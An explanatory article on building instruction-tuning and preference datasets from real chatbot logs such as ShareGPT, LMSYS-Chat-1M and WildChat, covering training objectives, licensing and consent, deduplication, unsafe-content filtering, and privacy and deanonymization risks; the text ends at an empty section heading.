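# Using real user prompts to build instruction-tuning and preference datasets

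## What prompts do in training and where the real ones come from

A chat model starts as a pretrained language model, a network trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text. It may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second phase, post-training, and almost every step of that phase begins with a prompt, the text that a user sends to a chatbot. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), calls prompts "the essential component for all post-training stages".

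Developers can pay people to write prompts, generate synthetic prompts with a language model, or take real users' prompts from a conversation log, which is a stored collection of exchanges between users and a deployed chatbot. Seeding means taking prompts from an existing source and attaching new answers or preference labels to them. Open research has relied mainly on three public logs: ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

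### One question on its way into a training set

Suppose that in 2023 someone types into a free chatbot, "my sourdough comes out dense every time, 70% hydration, what am I doing wrong". The service stores the message with the answer and some metadata. In LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), a record contains an ID, the name of the model that answered, the conversation text, an automatically detected language tag and the output of a moderation tool that flags harmful content.

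Later a developer downloads the log and cleans it. Cleaning includes removing identical or nearly identical prompts (deduplication), searching for personal details, and comparing the data with the tests that will be used to score the finished model. Test questions in the training data, known as contamination, make those scores meaningless. The usual check looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads as single units. Lambert and colleagues used runs of eight tokens and compared only the users' side of each conversation, because developers so often generate new answers that the old ones are not worth checking.

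The sourdough question survives. The developer now throws away the 2023 answer and asks a stronger model, the teacher model, for a new one. The prompt $x$ and the new answer $y$ make one example for instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

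Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. In the usual setup, the sum runs over only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to answer questions about sourdough rather than to write them.

The same question can serve a second time. The developer collects two answers to it, and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers. The result is preference data: a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Often at least one of the two is an on-policy answer, meaning that it comes from the model in training or from its immediate predecessor. Some developers use these triples to train a reward model $r_\phi$, which scores answers as the judge would, by maximising the average of

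$$\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The chat model then trains to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and maximises a similar quantity built from the chat model's own probabilities:

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

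The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chat model before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The value rises when the good bread advice gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the bad advice does.

The sourdough question is of little use in a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, the model earns a reward only when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, and no program can confirm why a loaf is dense. The data that Lambert and colleagues released for this stage consist of math problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. They used their WildChat prompts in the two earlier stages, 100,000 in each.

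### What the choice of prompts decides

All of these objectives are averages over the prompts in the dataset, so the prompts roughly determine what the model practises answering, while the teacher determines how well it learns to answer. If a set holds ten thousand questions about Python and none about baking, the student will learn very little about baking beyond what carries over from other topics and from pretraining, even if the teacher could answer baking questions well.

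Tülu 3 offers some evidence that removing training data for one kind of task mostly hurts performance on that kind of task. Lambert and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure what changes, on the instruction-tuning mix of their 8-billion-parameter model. Without the mathematics data, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1, while the score on the coding test HumanEval hardly moved (86.2 to 86.0). Without a group of synthetic datasets that covered mathematics, code and precise instructions, the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Without WildChat, the largest drop was on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers to open-ended requests. The model's win rate there fell from 12.4% to 7.5%, while its GSM8K score fell by only 0.4 points. WildChat supplied only about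 a tenth of the 939,344 prompts in the mix. Each ablation removed answers along with prompts, so these experiments cannot separate their effects.

Prompts in a chat log stay useful much longer than the answers. Of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 490,712 are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023 that was the site's default. Nobody building a chat model now would want it to imitate those replies, but people still ask the same kinds of questions, such as why their bread is dense. When Zheng and colleagues released the log, they wrote that "the prompts alone are already highly valuable" and that others could regenerate the answers with different models.

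In a test that supports the same conclusion, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, on two subsets of the log. The first held 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the second held 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's answer. The model trained on the first subset scored 6.03 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test with an LLM judge, and 47.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The model trained on the second scored 5.86 and 45.0. Zheng and colleagues attributed the lower scores to the open models' answers. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the prompts also differed and the first subset contained 33 million tokens, against 19 million in the second.

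Holding the prompts fixed separates the two more cleanly. *WildChat-50m* does this on a large scale. It collects replies to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, so the same user prompts now have dozens of alternative sets of answers.

Developers do not always discard the old answers, though. Lambert and colleagues generally kept an existing answer if a human or a frontier model had written it, so they took only the part of WildChat in which GPT-4 had replied.

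Later messages are also harder to reuse than opening ones. If the baker comes back with "tried the second one, no better" and the developer has replaced the original answer, the new one may contain no second suggestion, or a different one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from WildChat, in which a user asks for references and then complains, "The second one is not working." The paper reports that a language model classified 36.4% of user requests in the middle of longer conversations as able to stand on their own. Many others needed only the user's own earlier messages. For the rest, a developer has to keep the old reply as context, drop the turn, or accept a user who is reacting to text that is no longer in the conversation.

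### How three projects collected their logs

The oldest of the three logs came about unintentionally, from ShareGPT.com, a website where people could post their ChatGPT conversations for others to read. LMSYS, a research group with students and faculty from UC Berkeley and other universities, gathered about 70,000 of these conversations through the site's public interfaces. It converted the web pages back to plain formatted text, filtered out some inappropriate or poor samples, cut long conversations into pieces that fitted the model, and trained a chat model on the result. LMSYS announced the model on 30 March 2023 in a post, *Vicuna*. It released the model's weights and code, but wrote in the post that "There is no plan to release the dataset."

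Others therefore rebuilt it. An anonymous account on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, posted a reproduction with "ShareGPT Vicuna unfiltered" in its name, and according to Lambert and colleagues most later work used this community copy. So a paper that reports training "on ShareGPT" probably didn't use the data behind Vicuna, and two such papers may have used different data. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) notes that several snapshots and processed derivatives share the name, so it identifies its input as the two files in the community copy, with 77,000 records.

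Researchers still collect shared conversations, though the site is gone. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from the built-in share links that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude now offer. They searched the Internet Archive for web addresses that matched the pattern of these links and read the pages with an automated browser. Over 70% of the conversations come from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude.

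LMSYS collected its next dataset on its own site. The site began as a free demo of Vicuna and grew into Chatbot Arena, where visitors could put a question to two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better reply. They could also chat with a single model or choose which two to compare. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from all three interfaces, recorded between April and August 2023 with 25 models. Visitors did not have to register, so the figure of 210,479 users is a count of IP addresses. They were not paid either. LMSYS says that, to hold their interest, it made the Arena work like a game and regularly released leaderboards of the models. The prompts are short, averaging 69.5 tokens. *Dataset Signatures* also describes a later collection from the same setting, Arena Human Preference 140K, which pairs prompts from April to July 2025 with the users' votes.

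WildChat explicitly offered free access to ChatGPT in return for users' transcripts. Ai2 ran two public chatbots on Hugging Face, one connected to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4, which OpenAI charged for at the time. Visitors needed no account. *WildChat* (2024) presents the 1,039,785 conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, that the service gathered from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. The average prompt is about 296 tokens long, some four times as long as in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

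The service kept running, and the current release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to 31 July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that the full collection includes 1.54 million toxic conversations, which the public version leaves out. The public version therefore has 3,199,860 conversations, fewer than its name suggests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers in 90% of these, so the newer release differs from the older one in its models as well as its size.

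In the table below, the rows for ShareGPT and WildChat-4.8M follow Yan and colleagues. The other two follow the papers that introduced the logs.

| Log | Where the conversations came from | Conversations | Turns per conversation | Tokens per prompt | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Chats that users posted on a public site | 94,145 | 3.5 | 94 | 41 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free site with 25 models | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 69.5 | 154 |
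| WildChat (2024) | Free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | 296 | 68 |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | The same service, to July 2025 | 3,199,860 | 1.6 | 1,993 | 76 |

Several of these numbers are hard to compare because papers count differently. ShareGPT has about 70,000 conversations in the Vicuna post, 77,000 records in the community copy and 94,145 conversations in the table. Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M using a detector called Polyglot, while the comparison by Yan and colleagues lists 65. The gap presumably comes from the detection method, since many prompts are too short or too odd for software to identify their language reliably. Comparing the number of languages across papers is therefore nearly worthless.

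The size of a dataset also depends on the unit counted. One conversation can yield several prompts, and a filter can then remove most of them. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reports that OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, has 161,443 messages, of which 55,507 are from the user's side. Only 22,079 prompts remain after a restriction to English, deduplication and length checks. The public version of WildChat-4.8M has three times the conversations of the 2024 release but only about twice the turns (5.2 million). The user-simulator study counted 2,869,082 distinct conversations in it, of which 758,979 were already in the first release, so a developer who has the old log gains about 2.1 million conversations by downloading the new one.

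The figure of 1,993 tokens per prompt probably does not reflect a change in how people write. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes of traffic late in the collection period, with many prompts using identical templates for tasks such as translation. Automated programs seem to have been using the free service as well as people.

How a project collects its data also affects what people contribute. Yan and colleagues note that visitors to WildChat know they are being recorded, which may change their behaviour, while people who post a link have chosen a conversation they are willing to show. The researchers treat neither method as giving a true picture of chatbot use.

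### Who agreed to what

ShareGPT's users posted their conversations for friends to read. Lambert and colleagues object that these users never agreed to let anyone train models on their chats or release them as a dataset. Visitors to the LMSYS site, by contrast, had to accept terms of use that allowed the group to release their conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), WildChat's visitors had to consent twice, to the collection of their chats and to their public release for research.

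The value of that consent is debatable. *AI Fiction in the Wild* questions how many users read the agreement or understood its implications, and people in a hurry to use GPT-4 for free are unlikely to read terms carefully. Users also cannot consent on behalf of colleagues or relatives whose details appear in their prompts, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined personal disclosures in both WildChat and ShareGPT. Even so, giving users a warning they may have skipped is meaningfully different from giving them none.

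The licences differ more sharply than the consent does. According to *Value Portrait* (2025), LMSYS-Chat-1M has its own agreement, which allows developers to build models for research and commercial purposes but forbids them to try to identify people in the data or to pass the data on to third parties. A company can therefore train a product on these prompts, but a project would have trouble publishing a training set that includes them.

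WildChat's licence has become less restrictive. Ai2 first released the dataset under its own ImpACT licence. By August 2024, *WildFeedback* listed it under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute a database if they credit the source. When Ai2 moved Dolma, a pretraining corpus, to the same licence, it explained in *Making a switch* that researchers had found unexpected uses for the data that called for more flexible terms. Ai2 may have changed WildChat's licence for similar reasons. Hicke and Tomlinson also give ODC-By as the licence for WildChat-4.8M, and in September 2026 *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* still reported ODC-By for WildChat and the separate agreement for LMSYS-Chat-1M. There is some tension between ODC-By and what users accepted, because they agreed to release for research and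 the licence also allows other uses.

*ExpGuard* (2026) shows what the two licences mean in practice. It presents a content moderation dataset with 3,680 prompts from WildChat and 5,345 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It releases the WildChat prompts under ODC-By, but withholds the LMSYS prompts and explains how to request them from LMSYS.

There is no agreement on ShareGPT's licence. *Value Portrait* lists it as Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. That label presumably comes from one of the copies, and whoever uploaded a copy could not grant rights that belonged to the people who wrote the messages. Yan and colleagues were more cautious with the dataset they collected from shared links. They restricted it to non-commercial research and told users to comply with each platform's terms.

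### Why Tülu 3 left ShareGPT out

The Tülu 3 team wanted to publish all of its data, so it needed the right to redistribute every prompt. It excluded ShareGPT, which it judged to be of "questionable legal provenance", and used WildChat instead. It did not use LMSYS-Chat-1M either, and that dataset's ban on redistribution would have prevented the team from publishing it.

Excluding ShareGPT itself was easier than finding its prompts in other datasets. Developers routinely build new datasets from older ones, and a collection can contain ShareGPT prompts without mentioning them in its title or licence. Lambert and colleagues had to trace the origin of each subset by hand. They found ShareGPT prompts in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and removed that part. They also rejected HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, because its prompts drew on ShareGPT. The answers and ratings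 in these collections were new work by other people, but this didn't resolve the objection, which was to the prompts.

The converse problem concerns only the answers. OpenAI's terms of use, published in October 2024, give customers ownership of what its models write for them but forbid using that output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Hartford's *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, a post on a developer's personal blog, describes a flurry of online argument about what this update meant for data generated by OpenAI's models. One disputed point is whom the terms bind. A contract normally binds those who accept it, so a researcher who uses OpenAI's service to write answers is in a different position from one who downloads the finished dataset from a third party and has never agreed to the terms. A licence on the dataset does not obviously settle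 this, since Ai2 can waive its own rights in WildChat but cannot release someone else from a promise to OpenAI.

LMSYS ran into both problems at once in 2023. Its notice for the Vicuna demo, which it limited to non-commercial use, cites OpenAI's terms for the generated data and, separately, the privacy practices of ShareGPT. (It also cites the licence of LLaMA, the Meta model underneath.)

Replacing the answers therefore solves the problem of OpenAI's terms but not that of user consent. A ShareGPT question with a new reply from an open-weight model no longer contains OpenAI's output, though that model may have its own licence conditions. The person who typed the question has still not agreed to its use. A WildChat question with its original GPT-4 reply has the opposite problem, because the user consented but the reply came from OpenAI's model. New replies can also fall under OpenAI's terms,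 as when Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace answers they found too weak in an existing dataset.

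## Removing duplicates, templates, unsafe text and personal data

A developer who has the right to use a log still has to clean it. Bots submit the same request thousands of times, users paste in whole documents, and some messages contain abuse or other people's email addresses. Running the fast checks first makes sense because each one leaves less text for the slower checks.

### Exact copies

The check that takes the least computation removes exact duplicates. Software converts each prompt into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text, and keeps one prompt per hash. Lowercasing the text and reducing repeated spaces to one beforehand catches a few more duplicates.

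The developer has to choose which text to fingerprint. For instruction-tuning data, the toolkit in *CuratorKIT* (2026) hashes the instruction and the answer together. This suits a finished dataset but works badly on a chat log, because a chatbot often answers the same question in different words. Two records with the same prompt then get different fingerprints, and both stay in the dataset. If the developer plans to keep the prompts and replace the answers, it is better to hash the prompt alone.

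Removing duplicate prompts discards some information. If five hundred people type "hello", the repeats show how often people open with a greeting. A developer who wants the training set to mirror real use should record the counts before deleting the copies.

### Templates

Exact matching removes few templated prompts, which repeat a fixed instruction with a different piece of text each time. Zheng and colleagues grouped user prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 clusters and found that two clusters contained many prompts built on the same template. They suspected that scripts had submitted these prompts in batches. They left deduplication for future work, so anyone who downloads the dataset has to do it.

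WildChat has the same problem. To train models to imitate users, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counted 7-grams in the opening prompts and reviewed the most frequent ones. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. In a log the size of the 2024 WildChat release, that one template would make up almost 8% of the conversations, so about the same share of a random training sample would come from a task that somebody had automated.

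Individual users also submit near-duplicate prompts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes a WildChat user who submitted more than 30 similar requests for a story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington. Exact matching would keep every version because details change between them, such as whether a scarf is magical or which school the heroine attends.

### Three ways to find near-duplicates

The quickest method compares only the beginnings of prompts. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to look for unexpected behaviour in models and found large sets of similar requests from image-generation and data-labelling bots. They grouped prompts by their first 100 characters, ignoring differences in whitespace, and kept at most five from each group.

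MinHash compares whole texts. It breaks each prompt into overlapping runs of characters or words and treats the prompt as the set of its runs. The similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the share of all their runs that they have in common, known as the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Computing this for every pair in a log of a million prompts would take about 500 billion comparisons. MinHash avoids them with a trick. A hash function assigns every run a pseudo-random number, and the software stores only the smallest number for each prompt. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest number is exactly $J$. The software repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into $r$ bands of $b$ numbers each. It treats two prompts as possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band. All $b$ numbers in a band agree with probability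 $J^b$, so the chance of at least one full match is

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^b)^r$$

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a pretraining dataset of mathematical documents, uses 20 bands of 13 hashes. With those settings, a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.6 has a 2.6% chance of matching, a pair at 0.8 has a 68% chance, and a pair at 0.9 is almost certain to match.

The third method compares meanings. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The developer then removes prompts whose lists are closer together than a set threshold.

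Developers have turned to embeddings to address two opposite faults in MinHash, which can miss duplicates and can also delete prompts that aren't duplicates. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which covers a dataset of factual claims, adds an embedding step because MinHash misses paraphrases. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which covers a dataset of prompts for image generators, replaces MinHash with embeddings because MinHash can delete prompts that share a template but ask for different things.

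Suppose a bot sends product reviews to a chatbot, starting each prompt with "You are a product labelling assistant. Read the customer review below and answer with exactly one word, positive or negative. Review:". One review is "The kettle leaks." and another is "Lovely colour, fast delivery." Suppose also that a website recommends starting prompts with "I want you to act as a patient teacher who explains things step by step, in plain language, with one clear everyday example." One reader adds "How do vaccines work?" and another adds "What is inflation?" The baker from the previous section also asks "my sourdough comes out dense every time, 70% hydration, what am I doing wrong". The table gives $J$ for runs of three words, ignoring case and punctuation.

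| Pair of prompts | Identical? | Same first 100 characters? | $J$ | Is one enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sourdough question, and the same with "please help" at the end | No | No | 0.86 | Yes |
| The sourdough question, and "why is my sourdough loaf so heavy? I use 70% water" | No | No | 0 | Probably |
| The labelling bot's two reviews | No | Yes | 0.73 | Yes |
| The two questions for the patient teacher | No | Yes | 0.75 | No |

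Exact matching misses all four pairs. The prefix rule catches the bot's requests, but it also puts the vaccine and inflation questions in one group. If forty people copied the teacher opening and asked forty different things, a limit of five prompts per group would throw away thirty-five good prompts. MinHash does no better, because the teacher questions overlap slightly more than the bot's requests. Any threshold low enough to remove the bot's requests also removes the teacher questions.

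An embedding model will probably catch the reworded sourdough question. It might still treat the two teacher questions as duplicates, since their shared opening makes up most of the text.

Changing the length of the prefix reduces one kind of error but increases another. *Trust No Bot* removed conversations whose first 20 characters matched. That rule would catch the baker's "please help", but it would also delete "my sourdough comes out great, how do I freeze it". A prefix rule of any length misses a bot that puts the review before the instruction. Keeping five prompts per group instead of one is an easy way to lose fewer distinct prompts, and reading a sample of what the rule deletes is probably the only way to know whether it suits a particular log.

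### Using the sender to tell bots from people

Knowing who sent matching prompts helps in deciding which to remove. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, matched WildChat conversations by their first and last 50 characters. When matching conversations came from more than one user, they deleted them all, because manual inspection had shown that most came from bots. When the matches came from a single user, they kept the two earliest. This rule would keep two of the Meredith Lexington stories, which seems about right, but it would delete all the teacher questions.

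The rule also depends on WildChat's user labels, which are poor. Each label is a hash of the visitor's IP address and some browser details, but a whole university can share one address, and one person can have several. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 hashed addresses from WildChat-4.8M that probably belonged to shared networks because they had more than three countries, states or languages, or more than 161 conversations. This removed about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the log. The remaining 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million addresses, so a limit on prompts per address has little effect on most of the log.

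Limiting the number of conversations per user can change the mix of tasks a great deal, because a few very active users otherwise supply a disproportionate share of the training data. *Trust No Bot* reports that story generation was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat, while requests for explanations were the most common in a sample with one conversation per IP address and no shared prefixes.

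### Language, length and empty messages

Filtering for English removes about half of WildChat. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 3.2 million conversations and used the language tags included in the log to identify about 1.6 million in English. Automatic tags are least reliable on very short prompts and on prompts that mix languages, such as translation requests, so an English-only filter probably also removes some requests from English speakers.

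Kim and colleagues then treated each user message as a separate prompt. Removing empty messages and exact repeats left 2.3 million unique prompts. (The earlier total counted conversations, so the difference between the two is not the number of deletions.) Some prompts were as long as 700,000 characters. To choose a length limit, the researchers read the 200 longest prompts and 500 random ones. The long ones were mostly coding requests, writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. None of the security and privacy questions they were looking for exceeded 7,000 characters, so they deleted all longer prompts, along with those that began with known jailbreak phrases. That left 1.7 million prompts, about a quarter fewer.

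The limit rests on little evidence. Kim and colleagues found 14,727 security and privacy questions among the 1.7 million prompts, which is less than 1%, so their 500 random prompts probably contained only four or five such questions. The limit also suits only their purpose, since a developer who wants a model to edit long reports would want to keep the pasted documents.

Minimum lengths have similar problems. Karvonen and colleagues kept only transcripts of 400 to 8,000 characters, because very short prompts tend to get generic replies with little to investigate and very long ones take more compute to process. That minimum would remove the sourdough question, which has 77 characters. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) collected 20,680 English opening prompts from WildChat for *PromptPrint*, each 10 to 2,000 characters long, with a median of 98. A 400-character minimum would delete well over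 half of that sample. For general chat training, a minimum of 10 or 20 characters and a spot check of what it removes would do less damage.

### Unsafe requests

Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M as unsafe if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any message in it. The tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the dataset. Sexual content was the most common category, with 33,968 conversations, followed by harassment with 21,167. Self-harm had 863. A conversation can belong to several categories.

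Zheng and colleagues expected the real number of unsafe conversations to be higher, because they had found many harmful ones that the tool had not flagged. They built a difficult test of about 110 messages, mostly toxic ones that an earlier version of the tool had missed. On a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1, the newer version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because most of the messages were chosen for being missed before, the test shows that the tool has blind spots but not how many unsafe conversations it misses in the whole log.

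LMSYS-Chat-1M includes 54,427 conversations flagged as unsafe so that others can study them, which leaves developers to decide which ones to remove. Some are flagged only because of the model's reply, so a developer who intends to replace the replies can keep harmless questions by checking only the flags on the user's messages. A flag also identifies a subject more reliably than an intention, so a filter for self-harm may well remove messages from people asking for help, which a chat model should be able to answer well.

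The toxic conversations left out of WildChat's public version made up about a third of the full collection. The gap between a third and 5% may be due as much to different detection methods as to different users.

If a developer removes every unsafe request, the training data has no examples of how to decline one. One solution is to replace the unsafe requests in the chat log with prompts from datasets designed for safety training. For Olmo 3, a later family of open models that reuses part of Tülu 3's data, Ai2 removed WildChat conversations tagged as unsafe, then added about 90,000 prompts from three safety datasets to the instruction-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Other developers keep some unsafe prompts for preference training.

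### Model names and irrelevant topics in Olmo 3

Chat logs often contain references to the chatbot that produced them. Users address ChatGPT by name or ask about its knowledge cutoff, and the replies mention OpenAI. A model trained on such text may identify itself as another company's product. Replacing the old answers with ones from a teacher model solves only part of the problem, because the names remain in the prompts and the teacher may add its own name to the new answers.

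The Olmo 3 team searched both prompts and answers for mentions of other developers and of cut-off dates. Filtering by keyword in this way can also remove legitimate questions, such as "How does ChatGPT differ from a search engine?" Questions about chatbots are not rare. In a sample of 450 security and privacy prompts, balanced across nine categories, Kim and colleagues found that 10.2% asked about the model itself.

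This was one of six rule-based filters that the team applied to the instruction-tuning data for its reasoning models. The others removed:

- data with non-commercial or unclear licences
- answers whose reasoning broke off before the end
- answers that failed a check for their subject, such as code that did not pass its tests
- answers that repeated the same sentence or paragraph at least ten times, or a phrase at least fifty times
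- answers with too many Chinese characters (5% or more), or with Chinese political values in the reasoning

Most of these filters concern the answers, and each removed at most about 1% of the data in most of the sources.

The team then sorted the data by topic, using a classification that OpenAI had developed for ChatGPT queries, and removed or thinned out WildChat topics that were irrelevant to the model. These included requests for images, which Olmo 3 cannot generate, and the many simple greetings. WildChat supplied 83,054 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team filtered again for irrelevant requests and for answers that claimed to come from another model, which left 76,209 prompts.

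The team reported that topic filtering improved the model's behaviour "qualitatively". It judged this using an internal set of handwritten questions for informal testing, so there is no score for how much the filter helped. The reasoning behind the filter is still sound, at least for image requests, because a text model can learn only to refuse them or to pretend to fulfil them, and a few hundred examples ought to be enough to teach refusal.

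WildChat's repetitive fiction was a problem again in the reinforcement learning data, so the team kept at most ten prompts that mentioned any one character. For example, it would keep only ten prompts about Meredith Lexington, even if their openings differed.

### Personal data that survives automated removal

The groups that released the logs tried to remove personal data. Zheng and colleagues said they made their best effort to delete conversations that contained any. The WildChat team used Presidio, a rule-based Microsoft tool that searches for names, numbers and addresses. *Trust No Bot* examined what was left by running a second detector, a commercial Microsoft Azure service, on 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address. The detector found some kind of personal information in more than 70% of the queries.

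That figure includes text that isn't personal data. The detector counts names, and many of the names in WildChat belong to characters in stories. It also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. But most of what it flagged in the rarer, more serious categories was sensitive. The researchers checked the email, postal and IP addresses by hand and found that almost all of the labels were correct and that many of the addresses belonged to real people. The text labelled as bank account numbers contained none, but most of it was access tokens for online services. One label for a passport number was correct.

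Presidio missed so much partly because it relies on well-formatted text, and people do not write to a chatbot in a standard format. For example, a programmer might paste in a file whose first lines contain a colleague's full name and work email, or a professor might paste in notes for a student's recommendation letter. About 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests contained detectable personal information.

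Even a perfect detector of names and numbers would miss sensitive subjects that don't count as personally identifying, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which came up in almost 15% of the queries. For example, one user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The Azure detector correctly flagged nothing, because the message contained nothing that met its definition of personally identifying information.

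Instruction tuning usually trains the model only on the answer, so the model is not trained to write a phone number that appears only in the question. Translation and code editing are riskier because the answer repeats content from the question, so the model can be trained to write the personal details it contains. A translated letter contains the same names as the original, and corrected code usually keeps the same header, including any personal details in it.

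Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found a high rate of duplication among memorised sequences, especially in WildChat and in Enron's corporate emails. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cites earlier work in which near-duplicates contributed to memorisation at up to 0.8 times the rate of exact duplicates. Deduplication therefore also protects privacy, but a developer who removes only exact copies gets only part of the benefit. Deduplication doesn't keep prompts private if the developer publishes the training set, because anyone can then read them directly.

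### Identifying users without their names

Someone who reads a published log can also try to identify a user by combining details that reveal little separately. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a test on 1,916 anonymised ChatGPT sessions from a research group with at most twelve possible users. An AI agent started from hints about a location and an employer, narrowed the search by role and research topic, and matched events in the chats with public career histories. It correctly named one member of the group. The researchers could confirm this single success only because they knew who was in the group.

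Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a larger test in which they knew each speaker's identity. They generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people and asked AI models with web search to identify the speakers. The strongest set-ups named just under half. When Wen and Li masked names, organisations and other named entities in a sample of transcripts that the models had identified, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3%. The test conditions made identification easier, because the people had all discussed themselves publicly on Reddit and each interview had eight rounds of answers about their work. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in anonymised form, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most prompts in a chat log reveal much less than an interview, but a long conversation about someone's job may reveal just as much.

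Writing style is another clue to who wrote a prompt. Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat IP addresses to predict which address a new prompt came from. Its first guess was right 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Word choice mattered more than meaning. A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases reached 63.0%, while one using embeddings reached 52.4%.

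The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the classifier chose among 1,034 candidates who always included the writer. An outsider would not know that the writer was among them. When the text could also come from someone outside the candidate set, the best method had an error rate of 38%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The data may also have made the task too easy. Patel and colleagues chose the most active users, and none of the filters they list removes near-duplicates. A classifier can recognise yet another Meredith Lexington story without learning much about the writer's style. The researchers argue that shared and changing IP addresses make their figures a lower bound, but repeated templates push the figures up.

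Pham and colleagues did remove templates, and they allowed for anonymous conversations from strangers, whose earlier conversations the attacker doesn't have. Their attacker compares each anonymous conversation with earlier ones from known users and picks the closest match. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 10% of strangers, the attack correctly identified at least one conversation for up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. That seems a more realistic estimate for a cleaned log, and in a large log it is still many people. For programmers using coding agents, the figure was 50–75%, though from only about 30 people. Attacks on longer text do better. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) linked pseudonymous online profiles, finding up to 68% of the true matches when 90% of the matches they claimed were correct.

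The two WildChat studies disagree about whether rewriting prompts defends against these attacks. A full paraphrase reduced the accuracy of Patel and colleagues' classifier from 64.2% to 42.9%, but Pham and colleagues tested several rewriting tools and found that they made almost no difference. The results probably differ because Patel and colleagues' classifier relied heavily on word choice, which a paraphrase changes, while Pham and colleagues compared embeddings, which still reflect what the person was asking about. Rewriting also removes much of the benefit of using real prompts, since they no longer read as users wrote them.

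Two other measures take less effort and lose less useful data. Developers can delete the hashed addresses, locations and timestamps before releasing a dataset, which makes it harder to link one person's conversations. They need these fields for deduplication but not for training. They can also replace identifying details with plausible false ones instead of blanks. A recommendation letter for an invented student at an invented college is just as useful for training. In Wen and Li's tests, replacing details this way halved the models' average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

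## Finding and removing benchmark questions

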